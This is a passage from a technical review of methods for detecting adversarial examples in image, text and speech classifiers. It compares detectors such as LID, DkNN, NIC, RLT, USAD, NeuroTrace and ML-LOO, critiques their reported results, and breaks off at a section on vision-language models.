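Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.4. Neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1, because none is much closer than the others. Attacked images tend to have high LIDs, which fits the idea that an attack pushes an image off the surface that clean images lie on. Ma and colleagues computed LID at every layer and trained a classifier on the values for clean, noisy and attacked images.

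Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) uses the neighbours' labels. For each layer, it finds the k training images with the most similar activations. It then adds up, over all layers, the number of neighbours whose label differs from a candidate label j:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers of (number of neighbours with a label other than j).

The system has already computed the same count for a set of held-back clean images. The credibility of label j is the share of those images whose count was at least as high as the count for j. Suppose an attacked image of a bicycle is labelled "bird", and the system uses three layers with five neighbours per layer. If the neighbours are mostly bicycles in the early layers and all birds in the last, 8 of the 15 might have a label other than "bird". If only 2% of the clean images had a count of 8 or more, the credibility of "bird" is 0.02 and the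 label is suspect.

DkNN comes closer than the Mahalanobis score to checking a prediction against other evidence, because the early layers can support a different label from the late ones. It can also be used to correct predictions, by returning the label with the highest credibility. But it has done badly in later tests. Yun and colleagues report ROC-AUCs between 0.51 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, where chance is 0.5.

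Such comparisons depend a lot on the set-up. Lee and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.997 for LID against FGSM on CIFAR-10, while Yun and colleagues report 0.736. Both trained the detector on FGSM, but their networks and attack settings differed, so scores from different papers are weak evidence of which detector is better.

Neighbour methods also have to store their reference images. Yun and colleagues calculate that keeping 1,024 numbers for each of 40,000 images takes over 23 times as much space as the weights of a ResNet-110.

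### Training a second network on activations

All the methods so far use a formula that somebody chose. Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, left that choice to a second network. DLA stands for Dense-Layer-Analysis, after the dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. The method has three steps:

1. Attack the protected model to produce a large set of adversarial examples.
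2. Run the clean and attacked images through the protected model, and join the activations of all its dense layers into one long list per image.
3. Train a small network, the alarm model, to tell the two kinds of list apart.

Sperl and colleagues trained a separate alarm model for each attack and measured its F1 score, an average of the detection rate and the share of flagged images that are attacks, weighted towards the lower of the two. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the scores were all above 0.97. On CIFAR-10 they ranged from 0.727 to 0.855, and the models wrongly flagged an average of 22% of legitimate images, which would make them unusable for most purposes.

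They also trained an alarm model on all the attacks together and considered it superior, citing an F1 score of 0.932 on CIFAR-10 for one of their two networks. That score is misleading because the test pooled several attacks, so attacked images greatly outnumbered clean ones. With five attacked images for each clean one, a detector that flagged every image would score 0.91. When FGSM was the only attack tested, the same alarm model had an accuracy of 0.708 and an F1 score of 0.771. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, those figures imply that it flagged about 57% of the clean ones.

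One of their side experiments is more encouraging. They tried to train an alarm model to recognise clean images that the network had misclassified, and it couldn't. This suggests that attacks leave a pattern in the activations beyond whatever goes with an ordinary mistake. The approach also reached F1 scores of 0.960 on altered film reviews and 0.820 on altered speech recordings, so it isn't limited to images.

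### Do attacks cause a few large shifts?

Yun and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) went back to fitting on clean images only. They started from their "A Few Large Shifts" assumption, which is that an attack's effect grows mostly in a few steps between consecutive layers.

To test it, they compared each clean image x with an altered version x′ and computed

d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖² / D_k and A_k = d_{k+1} / (d_k + a small constant),

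where D_k is the number of activations in layer k. A_k is the growth from one layer to the next. They measured it under harmless changes (random crops, flips and noise) and set a bound for each step at the mean plus three standard deviations.

The tests covered 12 combinations of dataset and network, pairing CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet each with two ResNets and two VGG networks. On average, at least one step exceeded its bound for 3.57% of harmless changes and 87.51% of attacks. The largest step accounted for 70.17% of an attack's total growth. PGD exceeded a bound almost every time and Carlini-Wagner about three-quarters of the time, probably because Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that works.

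The gap is large, but part of it may come from the choice of harmless changes. A crop or flip alters the pixels far more than an attack does, so the initial difference has less room to grow. Noise is a fairer comparison, but the bounds combine it with crops and flips.

The location of the largest step also varied. On CIFAR-10 it was most often the last step, from the final hidden layer to the output, where a successful attack has to cause a change anyway. On ImageNet with the VGG networks it was most often the first. A detector therefore can't rely on one fixed layer.

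### Recovery testing

The measurements above need the clean original, which a working detector doesn't have. Recovery testing (RT) gets around this by predicting what the earlier activations should have been. For each of n intermediate layers, Yun and colleagues train a small network R_k on clean images to reconstruct that layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer, L. The reconstruction error is

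e_k(x) = ‖z_k(x) − R_k(z_L(x))‖².

For a clean image of a bicycle, the last hidden layer and the earlier ones agree, so the reconstruction errors are small. If an attack makes the last hidden layer resemble that of a bird image while an earlier layer still resembles that of a bicycle image, the reconstruction is wrong. In general, the error must rise if the real activations move much further than the reconstructed ones, or vice versa.

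The score combines the size of the errors with how concentrated they are:

RT(x) = [ log n − H(p) ] · log( (1/n) Σ e_k ).

Here p_k = exp(e_k) / Σ exp(e_j) is layer k's share of the error, and H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k is the entropy of those shares. Entropy is highest, at log n, when all the shares are equal, so the bracketed term is zero when the error is spread evenly and grows as the error concentrates in one layer.

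With four layers, errors of (1, 1, 1, 1) give equal shares, so the bracket and the score are both 0. Errors of (1, 1, 1, 6) give the last layer a share of 0.98. The entropy falls to 0.12, and the bracket is 1.39 − 0.12 = 1.27. The average error is 2.25 and its logarithm is 0.81, so the score is about 1.27 × 0.81 = 1.03.

Errors of (6, 6, 6, 6) also score 0, although every layer is badly off. Because the shares depend on differences between the errors, the score depends on their units. Errors of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6) have the same proportions as (1, 1, 1, 6) but score −0.04.

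Concentration, the part of the score that comes from the hypothesis, contributes little. When Yun and colleagues removed it, the average ROC-AUC over five attacks fell by 0.010, compared with 0.100 when they removed the error size. This suggests that RT works mainly because attacks make the reconstructions worse, regardless of where the errors are.

### Logit-layer testing and the combined score

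RT can't check the output layer, because no later layer exists to reconstruct it from. This matters on CIFAR-10, where the largest shift was most often at exactly that step. Logit-layer testing (LT) covers it. (Logits are the output layer's raw scores, before the network turns them into probabilities.)

LT alters the image slightly and measures how much the prediction changes compared with the intermediate activations. Yun and colleagues use a handful of alterations, each a matrix W_g that transforms the image. Every matrix starts out leaving the image as it is. Training on clean images then adjusts it until it changes the intermediate activations as much as possible while barely affecting the prediction. The score is

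LT(x) = (1/G) Σ [ log( H · Δℓ_g + c ) − log( Δz_g + c ) ],

where G is the number of alterations and c is a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. H is the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities, which is low when the network is confident. Δℓ_g is the squared distance between the altered image's probabilities and a perfectly certain vote for the original label. Δz_g is the average squared change in the intermediate activations.

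When H is 0.5 and Δz is 2, a stable prediction with Δℓ = 0.02 has a score of log(0.005) = −5.3. If the alteration nearly overturns the prediction, with Δℓ = 0.8, the score rises to log(0.2) = −1.6. But if an attack has made the network almost certain of the wrong label, so that H is only 0.001, the score is −7.8 even with Δℓ = 0.8, which is lower than for the clean image.

The combined score, RLT, can still catch that case. It converts RT and LT to percentiles among clean images, turns each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal distribution, and adds the squares:

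RLT(x) = RT_norm(x)² + LT_norm(x)².

An image at the 97.5th percentile for RT and the 84th for LT scores 1.96² + 0.99² = 4.8, while clean images average 2. Squaring makes the 2.5th percentile contribute as much as the 97.5th, so unusually low RT or LT scores also raise the total. This may be why entropy matters so much for some attacks. Without entropy, LT's ROC-AUC against PGD fell from 0.986 to 0.594.

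### Results and cost

The strongest competing method in Yun and colleagues' tests was BEYOND, which He and colleagues published in 2024. BEYOND makes many altered copies of an image and passes them through a separate encoder, a network trained without labels to represent images. It then checks how closely the copies agree with the original, because copies of an attacked image tend to agree less than copies of a clean one. Like RLT, BEYOND can be fitted without attacked images.

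The table gives ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 as the protected model. LID had trained on the attacks it faced.

| Detector | FGSM | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 0.616 | 0.521 | 0.595 |
| LID | 0.736 | 0.563 | 0.859 |
| BEYOND | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| RT alone | 0.999 | >0.999 | 0.854 |
| LT alone | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.975 |
| RLT | 0.999 | >0.999 | 0.960 |

RT is weak against the Square attack, and LT compensates for most of that weakness. Combining them doesn't always help, though. Against Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, the combination, RLT, had a ROC-AUC of 0.912, while LT alone had 0.941 and BEYOND had 0.955.

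The AutoAttack figure for RLT also conflicts with another result in the same paper. On the same dataset and network, with a threshold loose enough to flag half of all clean images, RLT caught 93.87% of AutoAttack images. A detector that misses 6% of attacks at that threshold can't have a ROC-AUC above 0.97. Either the two tests used different set-ups or one of the figures is wrong, which is a reason for some caution about the near-perfect scores.

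RLT's clearest advantage over BEYOND is its size. It has 1.49 times as many parameters as the ResNet-110, while BEYOND has 11.91 times as many. The difference in computation is smaller, with RLT using 0.49 billion operations per image and BEYOND using 0.72 billion.

RLT can be shrunk much further. Against PGD attacks on CIFAR-100, a version that added only 4% to ResNet-110's parameters had a ROC-AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.998 for the largest version. Shrinking the detector reduces its accuracy more when the protected model is small. With MobileNet, a network designed for phones, cutting the detector from 1.89 to 0.07 times the model's size lowered its ROC-AUC from 0.974 to 0.877.

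### Testing a batch of images together

A single attacked image may look only slightly odd, but a group of them can differ clearly from a group of clean ones. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a batch of incoming images against a reference set of clean images. Earlier tests of this kind mostly compared the average activations of the two sets and needed large batches. One detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59% of attacked batches of 20.

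Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks often change the spread of the activations more than their average, so USAD uses two measures of spread. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how scattered the two sets are:

V(Z) = average ℓ(z, z) − average ℓ(z, z′) and VD = (V(X) − V(Y))².

Here ℓ is the similarity between the activations of two images, equal to 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other and incoming images 0.3, the scatters are 0.4 and 0.7, and VD is 0.09. Because the difference is squared, VD also increases when a batch is unusually tightly packed.

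Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how each image responds to noise. The system adds random noise to an image several times and computes the covariance matrix Σ_x of the resulting activations. It then compares the matrices of the two sets, using a similarity ρ between matrices:

PCD = average ρ(Σ_x, Σ_x′) + average ρ(Σ_y, Σ_y′) − 2 · average ρ(Σ_x, Σ_y).

The result is close to zero if matrices from different sets are as similar as matrices from the same set. An attacked image often lies near a boundary between classes, so noise should affect it differently than a clean image.

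USAD puts the two numbers in a vector v and computes vᵀS⁻¹v, where S is their covariance over batches of clean images. This has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance. To decide whether the result is too large, USAD pools X and Y, splits the pool at random many times, and recomputes the statistic for each split. It flags the batch if the original value exceeds 95% of the values from the random splits, which keeps the false alarm rate on clean batches at about 5%.

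On CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every batch of ten images attacked by PGD with a budget of 4/255, while the best competing test flagged 75% of batches. VD alone did as well as the combination, and PCD alone flagged only 49%, so PCD is useful mainly as protection against attackers who try to evade VD.

Attacks are harder to detect in batches that mix clean and attacked images. USAD flagged 90% of batches of 50 that contained 20 attacked images, and 35% of those that contained ten. VD alone did better, flagging 99.8% and 78%. If one image in a hundred is an attack, most batches of 50 will contain none or one, and neither test is likely to detect it. USAD therefore suits a sustained attack better than an occasional one. It also can't identify which images in a flagged batch were attacked, so they need a separate check.

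### Fitting on clean images or on attacks

If a detector is fitted on clean images, its builder doesn't have to guess what attackers will do. Feinman and colleagues objected to an earlier detector network because training on generated attacks covers only some of the possible attacks, and nobody knows how large a share. Fitting on clean images also takes less computation. For each CIFAR-10 network they protected, Sperl and colleagues had to run every attack they wanted to cover on 50,000 training images.

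A detector fitted on clean images can identify unusual inputs, but not which of them are dangerous. Harmless images can therefore trigger it if they are unusual or come from a new camera. USAD has the same problem because its test responds to any difference in spread between the batch and the reference set.

Training on attacked images teaches a detector which differences matter. Lee and colleagues' method learns to give a weight near zero to layers that don't help separate clean from attacked images, whereas RLT always gives its two scores equal weight. This training can help when the attack is known in advance. Against FGSM on ImageNet, LID had a ROC-AUC of 0.992 after training on that attack, compared with 0.976 for RLT. But LID reached only 0.588 against Carlini-Wagner, even though it had trained on that attack too, so attack data can't make up for a score that responds weakly to the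 attack.

The two approaches are less distinct than they seem. RLT's fitted parts use only clean images, but someone still has to choose which layers each score covers. Yun and colleagues found that the best separate choices for RT and LT beat a single shared choice by about 0.01 in average ROC-AUC. Finding those best choices requires testing the detector on attacks.

Lee and colleagues estimate the class means and covariance from clean images, and use attacked images only to set the layer weights and a few other settings. With so few values to fit, the detector is less likely to overfit to one attack, and they could fit these values using FGSM, the available attack that needs the least computation.

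## Comparing activation paths and explanations

An attacked image can produce activations that look normal in each layer but form an abnormal combination across layers. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, illustrate this with two small layers. (The lead author is not the Ma who worked on local intrinsic dimensionality.) Clean images of class A activate neurons 1, 2 and 3 in the first layer, then 6 and 7 in the second. Clean images of class B activate 2, 3 and 4, then 7 and 8. An attacked image of class A activates 1, 2 and 3, then 7 and 8. Each group is common among clean images, but the two don't occur together, so a detector that scores each layer separately could miss the attack.

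Some detectors record how a network's activations change from one layer to the next. Others identify which pixels or neurons its prediction depended on.

### Invariants within and between layers

NIC (neural-network invariant checking) is based on an idea from software security. A running program can check that each instruction follows one of its permitted predecessors, and stop if it doesn't. A condition like this, which should hold for every legitimate input, is called an invariant. Nobody can write exact invariants for a neural network, so Ma and colleagues learn approximate ones from clean images.

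A value invariant covers the activations of a single layer. It is a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around clean examples and scores how well a new one fits inside. A provenance invariant covers two consecutive layers. Fitting one to the raw activations would be impractical, because a single layer in these tests could have 802,816 neurons. NIC compresses each layer first:

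1. Copy the network up to layer l, freeze its weights, and train a new output layer that predicts the class from layer l's activations. Call this derived model D_l.
2. Run the clean images through D_l and D_{l+1}, and join the two lists of class probabilities.
3. Fit a one-class model to the joined lists.

With ten classes, each joined list has only 20 numbers. A final one-class model combines the scores from all the invariants into one decision.

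Suppose an early layer responds to fur, beaks and claws, and the next responds to two wings or four legs. The model derived from the early layer might label a clean image "bat" and the one derived from the next layer might label it "bird", since bats and birds both have two wings. "Dog" followed by "bird" would be rare, so the invariant would give it a low score.

Ma and colleagues give a real example from a face recognition network that an attacker had retrained to return one chosen name for any photograph with a small patch on it. On a patched photograph of Mark Pellegrino, the derived model for layer 17 gave his name a probability of 0.87, but the derived model for layer 18 gave 0.93 to A.J. Buckley, the attacker's choice. On clean photographs, the two models usually favour the same person.

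The two kinds of invariant work best against different attacks. On CIFAR-10, value invariants alone detected every FGSM image, while provenance invariants alone detected 52%. For JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a lot, value invariants detected 58% of one set of attacked images and provenance invariants detected 94%. FGSM slightly shifts many activations from the first layers on, whereas JSMA shifts few activations but changes which neurons activate in later layers.

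In tests with 11 attacks and 13 networks, NIC caught about 90% or more of the attacked images in nearly every setting, and often all of them. Each figure comes from only 100 attacked images, so a difference of a few points means little. False alarms were the bigger problem. NIC wrongly flagged at most about 4% of clean images on the smaller datasets, but between 7.2% and 15.9% on ImageNet, where the photographs are larger and more varied.

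NIC adds fairly little computation because it reuses activations the network has already computed. It increased running time by 3% to 9% on the small datasets and by 18% to 28% on ImageNet. Detection depends heavily on the shape of the one-class models' boundary. On handwritten digits, models with a straight boundary detected 22% of FGSM images, while models with a curved boundary detected all of them.

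### The path an image takes

NIC's derived models summarise each layer as a list of class probabilities, so they don't show which neurons were involved. An activation path identifies the set of neurons or connections that contributed most to one prediction.

Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, find a path by switching off as much of the network as they can without changing its answer. They multiply each channel (one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces) by a gate λ, which starts at 1 and can't go below zero. For each image, they adjust the gates Λ to minimise

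L( f(x), f(x; Λ) ) + γ · Σ |λ|.

The first term measures how far the gated network's class probabilities are from the full network's. The second grows with the gate values, so it pushes them towards zero. The channels whose gates stay open form the path, and the list of gate values describes it.

For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the paths included an average of 13.5% of the network's channels. When Wang and colleagues switched off the most important 1% of an image's path, or 0.13% of all channels, accuracy fell by about 34%.

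An attacked image's path resembles that of the clean original in the early layers, then moves towards the paths of the attacker's target class in the later layers. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to recognise this pattern from the gate values. With one to ten training images per class, their ROC-AUC ranged from 0.879 to 0.919.

Wang and colleagues' results probably benefited from their choice of attacks. Each attack targeted a random class, and most random pairs of ImageNet classes have little in common. The paths diverged clearly when an attack made the network label a tabby cat as a car wheel, but were almost indistinguishable when the target was a tiger cat. Wang and colleagues left out attacks that accept any wrong label, because these mostly end in a similar class. UnMask also has trouble with similar classes, because similar animals share both visible parts and the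 channels that respond to them.

Clean images can have unusual paths too. Among photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, those with the fish at an odd size or position formed a separate group, and one photograph turned on its side had a drastically different path. Ordinary mistakes may also cause false alarms. The gates preserve the network's label even if it is wrong, so a clean image of a cat mistaken for a dog gets a path that ends at "dog" and may start like a cat's. Sperl and colleagues tried and failed to train an alarm model on ordinary mistakes, which suggests that attacks and mistakes affect activations differently. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested dense-layer activations, not paths.

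Finding the gates takes 30 rounds of optimisation for every image. Network profiling, the 2019 method that traces the critical flow of data through a network, avoids this optimisation. It starts at the output neuron for the predicted class and keeps the smallest set of incoming connections that supplies a chosen share of that neuron's value. For example, if four connections contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the required share is 80%, the path keeps the first two. The method then repeats this for the neurons at the other end of those connections, working back to the image.

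To get a typical path for a class, it merges the paths of many clean training images from that class. A new image's path can then be compared with the typical path for its predicted label. Suppose the merged path for "bird" has 40 connections in some layer. A clean bird uses ten connections there, nine of them on the merged path, so its overlap is 0.9. An attacked bicycle labelled "bird" also uses ten, but only five are on the merged path, so its overlap is 0.5. (The Jaccard similarity that UnMask uses would be awkward here. The merged path is so much larger than any single one that even the clean bird would score only 9/41, or 0.22.)

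A detector can use the overlaps in several layers as its inputs. Using a simple linear model, network profiling outperformed the gate method on six attacks, with up to 500 times less overhead. However, each extra training image can only enlarge the merged path, so the path for a class with very varied photographs may also overlap with those of many attacked images.

### Inference provenance graphs

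*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records far more of the computation than an activation path does. It turns each run of the network into an inference provenance graph and trains a second network to classify the graphs.

Each node of the graph is a channel in a convolutional layer or a single neuron in a dense one. The node stores the average of its activations, their overall size, and the share that are zero or near zero. NeuroTrace drops nodes whose activations fall below a threshold. It draws an edge wherever one node feeds another and labels the edge with the learned weight. For operations without weights, such as pooling, the edge label is 1.

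The detector is a graph neural network, which updates each node by averaging its neighbours' numbers and passing the result through learned weights. After three rounds, a node's numbers reflect activity up to three connections away. The detector then averages all the nodes and outputs the probability of an attack. So it can learn combinations such as a strongly active channel whose usual inputs are quiet. But a few odd channels in a large graph would barely change the final average, so the design seems best suited to attacks that disturb much of the network, as Ben Hmida and colleagues expect most attacks to do.

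NeuroTrace was tested on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. For each attack, the detector was trained on 800 clean and 800 attacked images and tested on 200 of each. SPSA, Square and SIA are black-box attacks, and APGD-DLR is part of AutoAttack.

| Attack used in training and testing | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.75% | 0.9945 | 91.0% |
| PGD | 97.75% | 0.9956 | 90.5% |
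| APGD-DLR | 97.50% | 0.9968 | 89.0% |
| Square | 98.00% | 0.9985 | 98.0% |
| SPSA | 98.50% | 0.9988 | 97.0% |
| SIA | 99.00% | 0.9998 | 99.0% |

A single detector trained on all six attacks did even better, with at least 99.75% accuracy on each. Ben Hmida and colleagues also report high scores when they trained the detector on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box ones, or the reverse.

The results are strong, but the attacks were easy to spot. The perturbation budget went up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 76.5/255, more than nine times the common 8/255. An attack that large disturbs the activations much more than necessary, so the results don't show how well NeuroTrace would detect attacks of the usual size. The last column is also imprecise, because 1% of 200 clean images is two images.

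NeuroTrace detected 99.75% of PGD images, compared with 90.09% for CIGA, a graph-based detector from 2024. Some of that gap may come from the training data. CIGA fits one-class models to the critical nodes of clean images, while NeuroTrace was trained on the attacks it was tested on.

It also isn't clear how much the graph contributes to detection. Ben Hmida and colleagues report graph sizes for three attacks on ResNet-20. The graphs averaged 2,330 nodes under all three, and the number of edges differed by less than 0.2%. The edge weights are the network's learned weights, so they are the same for every image. Most of the difference between a clean graph and an attacked one must then be in the activation statistics, which a simpler detector could use directly. Their proposed future work includes experiments that would separate these contributions.

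NeuroTrace also detected attacks on two malware classifiers. Its ROC-AUC was 1 on both, but its reported detection rate at 1% false positives was zero. These results contradict each other, and Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute the zero to the calculation failing when the scores separate almost perfectly. They tested only one attack on each classifier, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can be applied to data other than images.

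Running time and file size are the main obstacles to using it. Building one ResNet-20 graph took 16 to 21 seconds from start to finish and produced a 5.3-megabyte file. At 16 seconds each, 10,000 images would take about 44 hours. Ben Hmida and colleagues elsewhere report 15 to 25 milliseconds for the extraction, about a thousand times less, and don't explain the difference. They recommend the current version for audits and investigations after an incident, where delay matters less and the stored graphs could serve as evidence.

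### Which pixels support the label

Attribution methods divide the credit for a prediction among the input's features. The simplest is leave-one-out. For each feature i, it replaces the value with a neutral one, such as zero, and measures how much the probability of the predicted class c falls:

φ(x)_i = f(x)_c − f(x_(i))_c,

where x_(i) is the image with that feature blanked. If the probability of "bird" falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the feature has an attribution of 0.02.

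*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that attributions are more spread out in attacked images than in clean ones. It measures the spread with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the middle half of the attributions in a clean image lies between −0.001 and 0.002, the range is 0.003. In an attacked image, it might lie between −0.01 and 0.02, a range of 0.03. The paper suggests that attacks tend to move an image into an unstable region, which would explain why blanking almost any pixel changes the probability noticeably.

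This works less well if the attacker continues until the network is confident of the wrong label, because single pixels then matter little again. But the intermediate layers can still be sensitive to single pixels, so ML-LOO, the multi-layer version, measures how blanking each feature changes individual neurons in those layers. It computes the interquartile range of these changes for each neuron and combines the ranges with a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images.

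When trained and tested on the same attack, ML-LOO had a ROC-AUC of 0.999 against PGD and 0.997 against FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. The results against Carlini-Wagner show that such high scores can be misleading.

| Dataset and network | ROC-AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
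| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |

The ROC-AUC falls by only 0.037 from the first row to the last, but the detection rate at 1% false positives falls from 86% to 7%. The choice of detector can also depend on which of these measures is used. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector's ROC-AUC of 0.966 was lower than ML-LOO's, but it caught 48% of attacks at 1% false positives.

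Leave-one-out takes a lot of computation because the network has to run again for every blanked feature. If the detector blanks each colour value separately, a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 extra runs and a 224 × 224 colour photograph needs 150,528. The multi-layer version adds no further runs, since each run already computes the intermediate layers. Yang and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, which calculates attributions from the network's gradients, but leave-one-out detected attacks better.

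### Shapley values of hidden neurons

Blanking one feature at a time can mislead when features work together. Shapley values, from game theory, address this by averaging a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose that, alone, neuron A raises a score by 4 and neuron B raises it by 2, but together they raise it by 10. A contributes 4 if added first and 8 if added second, so its Shapley value is 6. B's is 4, and the two values add up to 10.

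Computing Shapley values exactly takes too long for a real network, so researchers use approximations such as SHAP. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) applies SHAP to the neurons of the layer just before the output. For each image, SHAP estimates how much each neuron pushes the prediction towards or away from each class. The resulting grid of values is the image's signature. A neural network trained on the signatures of clean and attacked images then detects attacks. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

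Fidel and colleagues give the example of a car image that was classified as a cat after an attack. Signatures of clean car images had five distinctive rows, one for each of five neurons that mattered a lot. The attacked image's signature kept two of these rows and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. They suggest that the two surviving rows correspond to robust features of cars and the three missing rows to non-robust ones. They call this speculation, and one example isn't enough to establish it.

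The signatures may also contain little information beyond the activations of the neurons they describe. The output layer computes each class's raw score as a weighted sum of these neurons' activations. If SHAP explains the raw scores, a neuron's Shapley value is therefore its weight multiplied by its activation minus its average activation. The signature is then a rescaled copy of the activations, and the method is close to training an alarm model on that layer, as Sperl and colleagues did. The scaling could still help the detector by emphasising the neurons that matter for each class.

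### Neurons tied to parts of a face

A signature of hidden neurons means little to a person. In 2018, Tao and colleagues introduced Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), which looks for "witness neurons" that correspond to features people would name, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The activation of a witness neuron for the eyes should change when only the eyes change, and stay much the same when everything else changes.

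AmI then builds a second version of the face recognition network that relies more on the witnesses. The reasoning is that a correct identification should depend on features people can recognise. If strengthening those features changes the predicted name, AmI flags the photograph.

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, set out the two adjustments. AmI weakens a non-witness neuron with an unusually high activation v to

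v′ = v · exp( −(v − μ) / (α · σ) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the witness activations in that layer. It strengthens a witness neuron to

v′ = ε · v + [ 1 − exp( −(v − min) / (β · σ) ) ] · v.

By default, α is 100, β is 60 and ε is 1.15. A non-witness two standard deviations above the mean loses only 2% of its activation. A witness two standard deviations above the minimum gains 18%. If β is 8 instead of 60, the same witness gains 37%, so a smaller β strengthens witnesses more.

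Ma and Ye reran the original code on the original data and found that the results depended heavily on β. The 2018 paper reported that AmI detected between 85% and 98% of the attacked images in six tests. With β at its default, Ma and Ye got between 19% and 66%. They could match every published figure only by choosing β separately for different attacks, with values from 8 to 19. The operator of a working system can't do this, because they don't know which attack is coming.

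Making the adjustment stronger also causes false alarms. Ma and Ye generated 6,705 images with Carlini-Wagner, and the network still labelled 5,385 of them correctly. With β at 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 mislabelled images, but also 4,948 (92%) of the correctly labelled ones. The correctly labelled images were failed attacks, not clean photographs, so this isn't an ordinary false-positive rate. Still, flagging so many of them means that the detector is reacting more to its own adjustment than to the attacks.

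AmI missed one attacked face on Linux with the Caffe framework, but flagged the same face on Windows and Mac with PyTorch. Ma and Ye suspect that the two versions of the face network differ slightly in accuracy. They compared only a handful of faces, so how much the software matters is uncertain.

AmI runs the network a second time for each photograph, which takes far less computation than thousands of leave-one-out runs. Its greater limitation is that someone must define the attributes. This is manageable for faces, which all have the same parts, but general photographs would bring back UnMask's labelling problem. It is also doubtful how well AmI protects a network, since Carlini challenged its defence in 2019.

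### Automata for text and speech

A recurrent neural network processes a sentence or recording one step at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each step. Its activation path is the sequence of these hidden states. Two hidden states almost never match exactly, so a detector has to group similar ones before it can compare sequences.

DeepStellar (2019) uses a grid to group hidden states into abstract states. It reduces the hidden states to a few dimensions and divides each dimension into equal intervals, so that each cell of the grid is one abstract state. Three dimensions with ten intervals each, for example, give 1,000 abstract states. DeepStellar then runs the training data through the network and counts how often each abstract state follows another. These counts produce a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each transition between abstract states. Dong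 and colleagues (2020) instead cluster the hidden states and learn a probabilistic automaton from the sequences of clusters, adjusting the number of clusters to find a suitable level of detail.

Suppose a clean review passes through states A, B, B and C, and the three moves have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The path's probability is their product, 0.12. An attacker replaces one word with a synonym that changes the network's classification, and the path becomes A, B, D and C. If the move from B to D has a probability of 0.01 and the move from D to C has a probability of 0.3, the new path's probability is 0.0018. Longer texts have lower probabilities because they involve more moves, so a detector should compare averages per move or texts of similar length. DeepStellar can also compare the sets of states or moves in two inputs' paths, much as path detectors compare connections.

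Dong and colleagues used their automata to detect adversarial text, and DeepStellar's tests included speech recognition. Once the automaton is built, checking an input takes little computation. The network has already computed the hidden states, so the detector only has to assign each one to a group and look up the moves between groups.

Choosing the size of the groups is hard. If they are too large, clean and attacked sentences pass through the same states and cannot be told apart, but if they are too small, many clean sentences make transitions that never occurred in training. Rare words, unfamiliar accents and unusual phrasing can produce unlikely paths at any group size, so this kind of detector may flag some speakers and writers more often than others.

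## Reading concept features in vision-language models

UnMask needs people to outline object parts and list them for every class. Models trained on pictures and text already connect pictures with a wide range of words, so a detector can use one of these models instead of those annotations. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, which counts how many attack-related features a picture activates inside the model. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measures how strongly a picture matches 70 general text prompts.

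### How a vision-language model represents a picture

CLIP, a well-known vision-language model, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls a picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a bicycle" and "a photo of a bird", and picks the sentence with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Adding a class only requires a new sentence, so CLIP's vocabulary is open.

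Vision-language models such as LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL generate their answers as sentences. An image encoder produces an embedding for each patch of the image, and a projection layer converts these embeddings into image tokens. A language model then processes the image tokens together with the user's text.

Attackers can fool both kinds. Someone with CLIP's weights can use PGD to push the embedding of a bicycle photo towards that of the caption "a photo of a bird". If a model's weights are secret, an attacker can compute the perturbation on open models and rely on it transferring to the secret one. The SAEgis paper cites a 2026 study in which attacks succeeded almost every time against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025.

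### Sparse autoencoders

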